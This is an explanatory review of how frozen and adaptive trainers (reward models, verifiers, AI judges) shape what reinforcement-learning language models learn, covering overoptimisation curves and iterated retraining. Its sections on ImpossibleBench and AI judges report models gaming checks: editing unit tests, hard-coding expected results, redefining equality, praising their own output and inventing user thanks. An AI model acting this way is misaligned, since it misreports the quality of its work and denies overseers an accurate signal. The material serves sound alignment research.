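# Frozen and adaptive trainers: how each shapes what a learner comes to value

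## What it means for a trainer to be frozen or adaptive

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, something rates the action, and an algorithm adjusts the program to make highly rated actions more likely. AI companies use this method to turn language models, which at first only continue a text word by word, into assistants that answer questions, write code and carry out tasks. The program being trained is the learner, or policy, a rule that turns a situation into behaviour. Whatever produces the rating is the trainer, which can be a person, a second AI model, checking software or an opponent.

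A frozen trainer keeps the same scoring rule and the same choice of training situations throughout training. For example, a company might fit a scoring model once and use it to train the learner from start to finish. An adaptive trainer changes during training in response to the learner's behaviour. People might rate the learner's newest answers, for example, and engineers might refit the scoring model to those ratings. The difference matters because no trainer rates everything correctly, and a learner that keeps raising its score tends to find something the trainer overrates. A frozen trainer goes on overrating it, while an adaptive trainer may correct the mistake or may shift along with the learner and make it worse.

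Both arrangements are old by the standards of the field. Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games in 2017, in experiments that Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats as the primary reference. Their scoring model kept learning from human comparisons of stretches of play while the agents trained, so it was an adaptive trainer. For InstructGPT, whose recipe became standard around the launch of ChatGPT, OpenAI first fitted the scoring model on 33,000 prompts, then trained the learner against the frozen model.

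### The training loop

Lambert's simplest example is a thermostat. The situation is the room's temperature, and the actions are turning the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F, which is exactly what the owner wants, and 0 otherwise. At first the thermostat switches the heater at random. Over many rounds, the algorithm strengthens the choices that led to reward, and the thermostat settles on heating the room when it is cold.

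With a language model, the situation is a prompt and the action is a complete answer. The learner writes one or more answers to the prompt, and the trainer scores each one. The algorithm then slightly adjusts the learner's internal numbers to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely and answers like the low-scoring ones less likely. This process repeats with new prompts many thousands of times. The developers' idea of a good answer enters the process only through the score.

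In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) call the difference between an answer's true value and its score the proxy gap. Reward hacking means raising the score without improving what it should measure, or even while making it worse. If training goes on long enough, the score can keep rising while true quality falls, which researchers call overoptimisation.

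### Where the scores come from

Most of what people want from an assistant has no formula like the thermostat's, so developers collect preference data. They show a person two answers to the same prompt and record which one the person prefers, repeating this many thousands of times. They then fit a reward model to these choices, usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and its answer.

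The standard way of getting from choices to numbers comes from a model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden strength p, and that the chance of a judge choosing A over B is A's share of the two strengths, p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score r gives:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

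When two answers have equal scores, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is 50%. It rises to 73% if the first answer leads by one point and 95% if it leads by three. The algorithm fits the reward model by minimizing −log P(chosen preferred to rejected) over the recorded pairs, which makes the choices people made as probable as possible. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, and a score of 0.8 is high or low only relative to the scores of other answers.

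The preference data also determine the reward model's scores only for the kinds of answers that people compared. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes the fit as underdetermined outside that range. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) explain in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* that as training changes the learner, its answers drift away from those in the preference data, and the reward model ends up scoring answers unlike those it was trained on.

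The usual protection is a penalty on drift. KL divergence measures how far the learner's output distribution has moved from its starting point. To estimate it, engineers sample answers from the learner, take the logarithm of the ratio between each answer's probability now and its probability at the start, and average. The result is in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Training then maximises:

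average score − β × KL divergence

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Lambert derives the best possible policy under this objective: take each answer's starting probability, multiply it by exp(score/β), and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. A large β keeps the learner near its starting point and a small one lets it chase the score. The penalty leaves the scores themselves alone, though, so an overrated answer stays overrated, and it holds back good changes along with bad ones.

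Human judgements are slow and expensive. Lambert puts the price of a single human preference in 2026 at a dollar or more, and that of a preference from an AI judge (a language model that developers prompt to compare or grade answers) at less than a cent. As a rule of thumb, he says, human labels have much noise and little bias, while AI labels have little noise and much bias. Bias is the bigger problem in training, because random errors largely cancel over many answers, while a consistent bias keeps pushing the learner in the same direction. The learner's score from the judge will not show this problem. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), learners came close to the maximum score both from judges that reasoned before grading and from judges that did not. A separate, larger judge found severe reward hacking only in the learners trained under the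 non-reasoning judges.

Some developers therefore base part of the reward on a rule-based check that an AI judge's biases cannot influence. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports relying in part on such a check, having found reward hacking in which the model praised its own output to score higher with an AI judge. This kind of check is called a verifier, software that tests an answer and returns a reward, typically 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. For a sum, the verifier extracts the final number and compares it with an answer key. For code, it runs unit tests, which call the new code with known inputs and compare the results with the expected ones.

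A verifier is normally frozen, which seems to be no great drawback when a question has one right answer. Lambert writes that most setups in mathematics and code don't use a learned reward model, because models in those domains are robust to overoptimisation. Wang and colleagues object that a verifier checks only the outcome, so it gives the same reward to a valid derivation and a lucky guess with invented reasoning. Both could be right about arithmetic, where it is hard to get a wrong answer past an answer key but easy to get bad reasoning past it. Frozen verifiers are more of a problem in code, since the learner can sometimes get at the tests.

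### What a learner can be said to value

A system's learned values are the outcomes its behaviour favours across situations, including those where the training score and the intended goal diverge. This definition does not imply feelings or an inner life. Some people instead define a model's values as whatever it states about itself, but according to *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), earlier research is mixed on whether such statements predict behaviour. Others define them as goals that the network represents internally, as in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022). That definition may better capture what values are, but behaviour is much easier to observe.

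Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) defined the behavioural meaning precisely and gave a simple test of it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. The coin was at the far right end of every training level. When they moved it, the agents still avoided enemies and obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going right had earned identical scores in training, so the score could not have distinguished between the two goals.

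Langosco and colleagues call the goal that the designers rewarded the intended objective, and the goal that the agent appears to pursue the behavioural objective. Their formal criterion compares how probable a run is if the agent was maximising some reward function with how probable it is if the agent was following some arbitrary rule. They average over many candidate reward functions and many rules. If the first explanation makes the run more probable and the agent still earns little of the intended reward, they count the case as goal misgeneralisation. The agent is competently pursuing, in a new situation, a goal that only coincided with the intended one in training. An agent that simply becomes incompetent in new surroundings does not qualify, and its failures are weak evidence of what it favours.

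Bayes' rule then ranks the candidate goals by how well each predicts the run. Several candidates may still fit a finite set of runs. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that their CoinRun agents might have been heading for the wall beside the coin, and it took further experiments to favour "go right". An agent can also learn a wrong goal even when its training data distinguish that goal from the right one. In a grid game from *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents collected apples for reward and used shields to protect themselves from monsters. Agents trained only on short episodes could come to prefer shields to apples even when there were no monsters, although training had rewarded apples and never shields.

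A higher benchmark score is weaker evidence about a learner's values than a test that separates the intended goal from its stand-in. On most benchmark tasks, the intended behaviour is also what earns the score, so learners with quite different values can do equally well. In two maze games from *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), every training method earned high returns on levels that did not separate the intended goal from its stand-in, including methods whose agents pursued the stand-in as soon as a level separated the two. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out that the same holds for language models. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a model that pursues the grader's approval behaves identically to one that pursues the intended objective.

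*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) deliberately altered the unit tests for ordinary programming tasks to contradict the written specification, for instance by changing an expected result from 2 to 3. The instructions told models to follow the specification and to stop and point out any faulty test, so every pass is a violation. GPT-5, the highest performer among the 2025 models tested, passed 76% of the tasks with a single altered result when they came from real software projects, and 2.9% when they came from a set of short coding problems. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised the test and returned the result it expected, or redefined equality so that every comparison came out true.

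The most useful comparison is between differently worded instructions. On the short problems, four versions of the prompt made no statistically significant difference to scores on the unaltered benchmark. But when the tests contradicted one another, GPT-5's pass rate fell from 92% under a loose prompt to 1% under the strictest. The unaltered benchmark alone would not have revealed this effect. A few sentences of instruction changed the model's pass rate this much, which is a reason to be cautious about inferring values from a single test.

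### What can change during training

Something changes in every training run, so it is easy to mistake a frozen trainer for an adaptive one. Four things can change independently.

A trainer is still frozen if its reward model stays the same while the answers it scores change. Those answers always change, because the learner starts to write answers it would not have written before training.

The scoring rule changes when engineers retrain the reward model on new comparisons or add something to it, such as penalties. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026), a language model analyses the learner's recent answers and writes penalties for bad habits the reward model appears to encourage. The same answer can then score lower late in training than it did early on.

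The training situations can change while the scoring rule stays fixed. In CoinRun, the reward for reaching the coin was always 10 points, but agents learned to go for it far more reliably when Langosco and colleagues placed it at a random position in just 2% of the training levels. An adaptive trainer makes changes like this in response to the learner, for example by looking for levels the learner plays badly. A syllabus that gets harder every month regardless of the learner's progress is a borderline case, neither frozen nor adaptive.

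If the trainer makes predictions about the learner, those can change too. A schoolteacher relies on such predictions when she sets an exercise to bring out a particular mistake. A trainer that chooses its signal by predicting the learner's response is strategic, and a trainer can be strategic or adaptive without being both. A reward model that engineers retrain each week on the latest answers is adaptive but not strategic, because it doesn't predict what the learner will do next. A teacher could predict how the learner would respond to each possible syllabus, choose the best one and never change it. That teacher is strategic but frozen from the first lesson on. Game theorists would call the teacher the leader and the learner the follower.

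### A worked example

The words "frozen" and "adaptive" leave out important details. Suppose, for example, that a learner can give honest answers, padded answers (correct but full of filler) or flattering answers, and that the reward model starts by scoring them wrongly.

| Kind of answer | True value | First score |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Padded | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Flattering | 0.2 | 0.9 |

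The learner always switches to the kind of answer with the highest score. At each retraining, people judge only the kind the learner is now giving, and that kind's score moves to its true value. Here is what four trainers get from the learner over five rounds, with the true value in brackets.

| Trainer | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Padded (0.6) | Padded (0.6) | Padded (0.6) | Padded (0.6) | Padded (0.6) |
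| Retrained, keeps old corrections | Padded (0.6) | Flattering (0.2) | Honest (1.0) | Honest (1.0) | Honest (1.0) |
| Retrained, discards old corrections | Padded (0.6) | Flattering (0.2) | Padded (0.6) | Flattering (0.2) | Padded (0.6) |
| Self-grading | Padded (0.6) | Padded (0.6) | Padded (0.6) | Padded (0.6) | Padded (0.6) |

Under the frozen trainer, the learner shifts to padded answers and keeps giving them. A KL penalty would reduce this shift but not eliminate it. Suppose the learner starts with 80% honest answers, 10% padded and 10% flattering, for an average true value of 0.88. With β at 0.1, Lambert's formula gives 44% honest answers, 41% padded and 15% flattering, which lowers the average to 0.72. Without the penalty, the average falls to 0.6.

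Retraining that keeps old corrections eventually leads the learner to answer honestly, but it first makes things worse for users. The first correction lowers the score for padding from 1.0 to 0.6, which leaves flattery with the highest score, 0.9. The learner therefore starts to flatter, and its users are worse off than under the frozen trainer. The next correction cuts flattery to 0.2, so honest answers, still at 0.8, now score highest. The correction after that only raises them to 1.0. Anyone who compared the two trainers after round two would have concluded that retraining does harm.

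If each retraining instead starts from the original scores and uses only the newest judgements, the first two rounds are the same as before. But when the trainer corrects the score for flattery, the correction to padding is lost, so padding's score returns to 1.0 and the learner goes back to padding. The average true value over each full cycle is 0.4, lower than the 0.6 from the trainer that never changed. The learner never switches to honest answers, because their score of 0.8 is always lower than the score of whichever mistake is uncorrected at the time.

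Real reward models may do better than this, because a network that learns to mark down padding may well mark down flattery too, which the example rules out. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds with real networks and simulated human labels. They found that keeping all the old data worked best, but that retraining on only the newest data still beat a single round, and they report no such cycle.

In the last row, the learner grades its own answers with no outside check, meaning a source of correct labels that neither learner nor trainer can alter. Suppose each round of self-grading adds 0.1 to the score of whatever the learner already does. Padding's score rises from 1.0 to 1.1 and then 1.2, and a switch becomes less likely each round. The learner appears to improve steadily, but users still get 0.6. If flattery had started with the highest score, self-grading would have entrenched it just as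 firmly. This trainer adapts, but its row in the table is identical to the frozen trainer's. Wang and colleagues suspect that something similar is common in practice, and that co-adaptation, in which learner and trainer adjust to each other, often stabilises a trainer's blind spots when it should remove them.

A strategic trainer could make the learner honest sooner. Since the learner always gives the kind of answer with the top score, the trainer could predict before training that correcting padding would only make the learner switch to flattery. It could then have people judge padded and flattering answers in advance. The scores would start at 0.8 for honest answers, 0.6 for padded and 0.2 for flattering, so the learner would give honest answers from the first round. This works only if the prediction is right and someone thinks of flattery and labels examples of it before the learner has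 produced any.

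## Retraining the reward model between rounds of training

In the worked example, the learner under the frozen trainer settles on padded answers, and true quality stops falling. A real learner can choose from far more than three kinds of answer, so it can keep finding ones that the reward model overrates, and true quality can keep falling. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how far it falls, and the paper's curve is still the usual baseline for judging whether retraining helps.

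### The curve for a frozen reward model

Plotting true quality throughout a training run would take a huge number of human judgements. Gao and his co-authors, all at OpenAI, replaced the human judges with a large reward model of 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers fitted smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to those labels, then trained learners against the smaller models. The gold model also scored the learners' answers, but the researchers did not use these scores in training.

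For reinforcement learning, one formula fitted the results well:

true score = d(a − b log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and the starting model's true score is set to 0. The constant a determines how quickly the score rises, and b determines how quickly the gains shrink. The formula fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

The slope of the curve is a − b log d − b, so the true score peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and then falls. The score returns to zero at d = exp(a/b), which is always about 2.7 times as far out as the peak. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, which are illustrative values and not fitted ones, the true score peaks at about 5 when d = exp(3), or about 20. By d = exp(4), about 55, the learner is no better than when it started. The peak corresponds to a KL divergence of about 400 nats, and the return to zero to about 3,000.

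The score that the learner trains on keeps rising all this time, roughly in a straight line with d.

Lowering b slightly, from 0.25 to 0.2, moves the peak from d = 20 to d = 55, where a learner with b = 0.25 has lost everything it gained. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models have a smaller b and almost the same a. More preference data also helped, though the trend was less regular, and reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

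They also interpret the two constants. Some of a reward model's error is random noise, and a learner that selects for high scores partly selects for noise that happens to raise the score. That makes the true gain smaller than the apparent one, but under simple assumptions about the noise it can't make the true score fall. They attribute the fall, and so most of b, to answers unlike any in the preference data. For example, if longer answers were always better among the labelled pairs, the reward model would keep rewarding length after it had stopped helping. Fresh labels on the learner's new answers should reduce this kind of error.

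### What later work has changed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula also fits methods that train the learner directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic fit.

Two of the secondary findings now look weaker. The first, from the 2022 experiments, was that a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early, since the true score at any given distance was the same with or without the penalty. The researchers warned that this might depend on their settings. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, then found that a small penalty, combined with cautious scoring by several reward models, prevented overoptimisation without reducing performance. The second was that a larger learner overoptimises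 about as much as a smaller one. As *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) points out, this is based on only two sizes of learner, and a later experiment with direct methods found less overoptimisation at 6.9 billion parameters than at 1 billion.

The biggest addition concerns the amount of preference data, for which the 2022 work gave no formula. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that under simple assumptions the best attainable gain in true score grows in proportion to

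√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. Whichever of the two is smaller sets the limit. Letting the learner drift further is useless once K exceeds log M, and extra labels are useless if the learner may not move. They tested the dependence on M with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller reward models. The formula explained between 95% and 99% of the variation, although for the smallest reward model plain log M did about as well.

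By this formula, adding labels improves quality slowly, since going from 1,000 comparisons to 4,000 raises √log M by only about 10%. But the proof assumes that someone picks the pairs in advance, without knowing anything about which answers are good. Retraining breaks that assumption, because the labels go to whatever the learner has just found to exploit. Aouad and colleagues leave this case to future work.

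### What the curve predicts for retraining

Gao and colleagues did make a prediction about it. Suppose that a learner covers the distance d in k equal stages and gets a new reward model for each stage. If every stage follows the same curve, each adds (d/k)(a − b log(d/k)) to the true score, and the k stages together add up to:

d(a − b log d + b log k)

Retraining therefore adds b × d × log k. With a = 1 and b = 0.25 again, four rounds would have a very large effect.

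| Distance d | KL divergence (nats) | True score, frozen | True score, four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 3.0 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 100 | 4.2 | 7.7 |
| 20 | 400 | 5.0 | 12.0 |
| 40 | 1,600 | 3.1 | 17.0 |
| 55 | 3,025 | −0.1 | 19.0 |
| 80 | 6,400 | −7.6 | 20.1 |

The peak moves out to four times the distance and becomes four times as high. This seems too good to be true. It assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances can be added together, as the researchers acknowledge. In effect, the learner must improve as easily from where the last round left it as it did from the original model. The researchers ran no experiment with more than one round.

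According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers of production systems rarely go through the training process only once, and they keep updating both the preference data and the reward models.

### Four rounds with real networks

Wolf and colleagues tested retraining directly. Each round of their procedure goes as follows:

1. The current learner writes two answers to each of 1,000 prompts.
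2. A gold model marks the better answer in each pair.
3. The researchers choose which labels to use from this round and earlier ones, and fit a new reward model to them. It always starts from the same base model.
4. They either use the new reward model alone or combine it with those from earlier rounds.
5. They choose where the learner starts: from the original model, from the end of the last round, or somewhere between the two.
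6. The learner trains for 6,000 steps against the resulting reward model.

The trainer is therefore frozen within a round and adapts only between rounds.

The learner was Pythia-410m, an open language model with 410 million parameters, which the researchers had first fine-tuned on example answers. The reward models had 70 million or 160 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for people. Each set-up ran for four rounds with eight random seeds, except one that had only four seeds. Every 300 steps, the researchers scored the learner's answers to 2,000 unseen instructions. They also applied a KL penalty, but with β at 0.0001, a drift of 200 nats subtracts only 0.02 points from the learner's reward, so the penalty can hardly have limited the drift.

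In the first round, the learners' true score rose and then fell as usual, dropping below zero beyond a KL of about 200 nats. After four rounds with restarts from the original model, true scores stayed positive even at high KL, whichever labels the researchers used. The gap between the reward model's average score and the gold model's also narrowed from round to round.

The improvement became small after the third round. Some overoptimisation remained in every set-up, and average scores understate it. The researchers also compared the full distributions of the reward model's and gold model's scores, which diverged at high KL in every round, most quickly in the first.

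More rounds of retraining might not solve the problem. Wolf and his co-authors relate their procedure to a theory of prediction in which a model's predictions change the data it later encounters. In that theory, a reward model is stable if training a learner against it and then retraining it on that learner's answers produces the same reward model. Repeated retraining provably reaches a stable reward model only under certain conditions, including that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the learner's answers. Reinforcement learning often violates this condition, because a slight change in scores can make a completely different kind of answer the highest-scoring one. The learner in the worked example switched from padding to flattery in this way.

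### Old labels and new ones

Training on the pooled labels from every round worked better than training on only the latest ones, most clearly between 50 and 200 nats. A sample from all rounds, no larger than one round's worth of labels, did slightly better than the latest labels alone but not as well as the full pool.

The pooled set probably helped mainly because it was larger, with 4,000 comparisons by round four against 1,000. Old labels can also stop the reward model from forgetting old corrections, as in the worked example, and *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) suggests this reason for mixing old preference data with new. But it can't be the main reason here, because the sample also contained old labels and gained little from them. In the 2022 experiments, there was almost no learning below about 2,000 comparisons. That threshold may not carry over to other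 models, but it suggests that the reward models trained on 1,000 labels were badly short of data. The published baseline is a single round with 1,000 labels, so a useful control would be a single round with 4,000, all on the original model's answers. If it did as well as four pooled rounds, the benefit would have come from having more labels and not from adapting to the learner.

The comparison with latest-only labels also comes from the one set-up that had four seeds, so the small difference between that method and sampling may not mean much.

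Pooling makes each retraining slower than the last, so the researchers looked for faster substitutes. They averaged the scores of all the reward models so far, took the lowest of those scores, or averaged the models' parameters to make a single model. With 70-million-parameter reward models, none of these matched pooling, and the averages did not clearly improve on the newest reward model alone. With 160 million parameters, the average score and the lowest score came close to pooling by the fourth round. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) avoids collecting new labels by reweighting the old comparisons towards answers that the current learner is likely to give.

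### Restarting the learner or carrying on

In all the comparisons of labels, each round began with a fresh copy of the original model. The alternative is to continue training the learner from the previous round, which saves work and is what the 2022 prediction assumes. Continued learners overoptimised again in the second round, and their average true score never rose above zero in the third and fourth. Restarted learners, whose reward models used the same sampling of labels, improved every round.

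The second round is the most informative because the learners differ only in where they start. Round one is the same in both set-ups, so the second reward model learns from the same kind of data in each. A fresh learner does better under this reward model than under the first, but a learner that has already overoptimised does not recover. Later rounds are harder to compare because each set-up collects labels on its own learner's answers, so a learner that produces bad answers also gets a reward model fitted largely to them.

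Starting each round from a blend of the network's weights at the start and end of the previous round worked better than simply continuing from where that round ended. Average true scores rose steadily, more so with the larger reward model, but the runs that had overoptimised most strongly still didn't recover.

Two learners faced equally good trainers but ended up behaving differently because one had spent an earlier round under a worse, frozen trainer. Adapting the trainer did not undo what that learner had picked up from the frozen one. This is the study's most important result for learned values, because it shows that a learner's behaviour can depend on its past trainers as well as its current one.

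It is less clear that the carried-over learners had acquired different values. A negative true score could come from fluent answers that reliably favour the wrong thing, such as length, or from incoherent text. Langosco and colleagues would count only the first as goal misgeneralisation, and an average score cannot distinguish the two.

Restarting with a new learner can also fail, as McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) showed in simple control tasks in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. A reward function learned alongside one learner sometimes could not train a new one from scratch. The old learner may have done well only because the reward function was correct about the situations it was in at the time, and a new learner passes through different ones. The corrected reward functions in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), however,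 mostly worked for new learners and for longer training, though in a glucose monitoring simulation, performance deteriorated when training ran much longer than it had during the repair.

This may be another reason why pooled labels and restarts work well together. A restarted learner begins with the original model's answers and moves toward the kinds of answers where earlier learners went wrong, and the reward model needs to be accurate throughout. Pooled labels cover that whole range, while the latest labels mostly cover the later answers.

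### Does loss of entropy explain it?

Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure of the carried-over learners to falling entropy. Entropy measures how widely a learner spreads its choices, and it is close to zero when the learner gives nearly the same answer every time. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only answers that the learner produces. If a learner flatters in every answer it samples, a corrected reward model can give them all low scores, but it has no honest answer to reward. Wolf and colleagues did not report any entropy measurements, so evidence for their explanation has to come from elsewhere.

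*Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) has the best test of whether losing entropy makes a learner harder to retrain. They trained Qwen-3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on competition mathematics and then on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks that require using software tools, and also did this in the opposite order. Learners trained with GRPO, a standard algorithm, lost nearly 90% of their entropy and did poorly on the second task. Learners trained with GRPO plus a mechanism that holds entropy steady kept improving. The pattern was the same in both orders, with results averaged over three seeds. Since the mechanism is the main difference between the two algorithms, this is fairly strong evidence that losing entropy does make retraining harder.

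The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) also found that early loss of entropy generally went with worse test results, and that a stronger entropy bonus improved them. In *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents, further training brought little improvement once entropy had collapsed. In response, the developers went back to a copy of the learner from before the collapse, which is a milder form of restarting, and continued with a larger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate.

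However, none of these learners had spent a round exploiting a faulty reward model, and loss of entropy doesn't quite fit the timing in the four-round experiment. The carried-over learners overoptimised again in round two, which required them to change their behaviour, so they can't have run out of alternatives by then. Loss of entropy explains why a learner would get stuck rather than why it would get worse, so it is a more plausible account of rounds three and four, when true scores stayed low.

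Two experiments could settle the question. The first is to carry the learners over with an entropy bonus and test whether they recover. The second is to give a carried-over learner the reward model from the restarted runs and measure how much of the problem the trainer causes.

### When retraining reinforces the mistake

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that retraining the reward model can strengthen the errors a learner exploits. The learner's answers shape the reward model's next training data, but ordinary training doesn't account for this influence and optimizes only for the current score. If the learner shifts toward answers that the reward model scores wrongly, the next training data will shift toward them too. A reward model that is too small to represent people's real preferences may then fit the new data but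 become less accurate on other answers.

They demonstrated this in a simulation where the learner chose a point in ten-dimensional space and the true value was highest at one spot. The reward model, a small network, received correct values for the learner's latest choices at every step and kept only the 50 most recent. The learner first moved towards the best spot and then drifted away. The drift was especially likely when the reward model was too small, and a larger one could make ordinary retraining work much better.

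One proposed fix adjusts the learner's reward according to how its answers would shift the reward model. In a test with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, a separate AI judge compared answers to 817 questions. Ignoring ties, it preferred the adjusted learner's answers to those from ordinary retraining 63% of the time. However, this version found the reward model's errors using the true preferences, which a developer would not have. A version that estimated the errors from successive reward models won 55% of the time, again ignoring ties, which made up 374 of the 817 comparisons.

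These learners also continued from one update to the next without restarting, so the result fits the four-round experiment well. In that experiment, too, the reward models were only 1% or 2% of the gold model's size, and the larger ones did better. Restarting breaks the loop by taking the learner out of the region where both it and its trainer have gone wrong. It doesn't guarantee success. When Baldo and colleagues retrained a reward model once on the exploits they had found, learners still hacked it, mostly in new ways.

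### Simulated judges and average scores

All of this evidence about repeated retraining comes from small models. A 410-million-parameter learner is tiny by the standards of 2026, and a more capable one might find exploits that four rounds of labels would miss. Gao and colleagues warned that their curve could break down once learners can deliberately manipulate the reward model.

The simulated judge is probably a more serious limitation. A gold model judges consistently and is correct by definition, so each retraining pulls the reward model towards the truth. People make mistakes, and some answers only look good to them. If a learner finds such answers, people will label them as good, and retraining will make the reward model more confident in the error. The reward model would then match the labels more closely, as it did in the experiment, but the labels would still differ from what people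 want.

The measure of success is also narrow. Wolf and colleagues compared average true scores on new instructions from the same collection they used for training. They did not single out instructions where a bias left in the reward model, such as overrating long answers, conflicted with the gold model's scores.

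## Online AI feedback: new answers scored by the same judge

In the four-round experiment, the reward model stayed frozen for 6,000 steps at a time. A language model can judge answers as soon as the learner writes them and give new feedback at every step. Researchers call this online feedback. Despite the name, the trainer usually isn't adaptive, because the same judge scores the new answers at every step.

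Bai and colleagues introduced reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) in 2022. Originally, the language model replaced people only in comparing answers, and developers still trained a reward model on those comparisons. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2024) found that this worked about as well as human feedback for summaries, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue.

### Asking the judge directly

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, dropped the reward model and asked the language model for a verdict during training. They combined this with direct preference optimisation (DPO), one of the methods that train the learner directly on preferences. For each pair of answers, DPO minimises:

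−log σ(β × (change in log-probability of the preferred answer − change in log-probability of the rejected answer))

Here σ(x) is 1/(1 + exp(−x)), the same curve as in the Bradley–Terry formula, and both changes are relative to the starting model.

Developers usually ran DPO on a fixed set of pairs of answers, often written by other models. Guo and his co-authors instead had the learner write two answers to each prompt, had a judge pick the better one, and updated the learner immediately. The learner was the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2 and the judge was the largest. The judge saw each pair in both orders, and the researchers averaged its verdicts to cancel any preference for the first answer.

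Their definition of "online" requires the current learner to write the answers and a labeller to label them immediately. The labeller can be a person, a reward model or a language model, and it doesn't have to change, so ordinary training against a frozen reward model counts as online. The PaLM 2 judge was also frozen, since its weights never changed and its instructions stayed the same within each run.

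New answers still made a big difference. Human raters preferred the online learner's summaries 64% of the time and those of a learner trained on fixed data 8% of the time; the rest were ties. The figures were 59% to 20% for helpfulness and 60% to 4% for harmlessness. In a four-way comparison of summaries, raters chose online DPO 58% of the time, offline DPO 7%, training on human feedback 6% and RLAIF 3%. The online learner wrote much longer answers, which raters tend to like, but it also scored higher among answers of similar length.

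The comparison changes two things at once, though, because the offline learner trained on human labels and the online one on labels from PaLM 2. The judge's quality also mattered a lot. When Gemini Pro compared the final summaries, online DPO beat offline DPO 82% of the time if the largest PaLM 2 had been the judge in training, 47% with a small one and 36% with the smallest. So training on new answers didn't guarantee an improvement over a fixed set of human judgements.

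Guo and colleagues also tried RLAIF's frozen reward model as the online judge. The resulting learner won less than 30% of comparisons with the one that PaLM 2 judged directly. They attribute this to reward models fitted to old answers becoming unreliable as the learner changes. A general-purpose language model may hold up better because it wasn't fitted to one set of answers. But PaLM 2 may also have been the better judge from the start, and the win rate doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

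A learner can exploit this kind of judge as well. In early runs on helpfulness, the learner tended to continue the conversation by writing a line in which the user thanked it for its help. The researchers stopped this by telling the judge to treat such answers as unhelpful. The trainer adapted in this case, but only between runs, after a person noticed the problem and wrote the correction.

Changing the judge's instructions is easy and has a large effect. When the researchers asked the judge to favour very short answers, average answer length fell from about 120 tokens (words or pieces of words) to about 40. Human quality ratings also fell, from 4.08 to 3.26 out of 5.

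### Why new answers help

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, removed the difference in labels between the online and offline learners. As in the 2022 overoptimisation experiments, a large gold model stood in for people and labelled a fixed set of pairs of answers. The offline learner trained directly on these pairs. For the online learner, they fitted a smaller preference model to the same pairs, froze it and used it to judge the learner's new answers. The online learner therefore had no extra information about what people want.

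It still did better on all four datasets, both at a given KL divergence and at its peak, although both kinds of learner eventually overoptimised. The researchers tested five possible reasons for its advantage.

Online training might help because it covers a wider variety of answers. Researchers tested this by saving every pair from an online run, shuffling them and training an offline learner on them. The learner did little better than before on three of the datasets, but came close to the online learner on Chat Arena, a set of chatbot comparisons. Training on the same pairs in their original order would reproduce the online run, so the order must matter. Light shuffling did no harm, which suggests that the pairs need to be close to what the learner currently writes but don't have to be exactly up to date.

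Poor answers in the fixed data did not explain the gap either. An offline learner barely improved on its starting point even when it trained on pairs of much better answers, generated by an online learner that had finished training.

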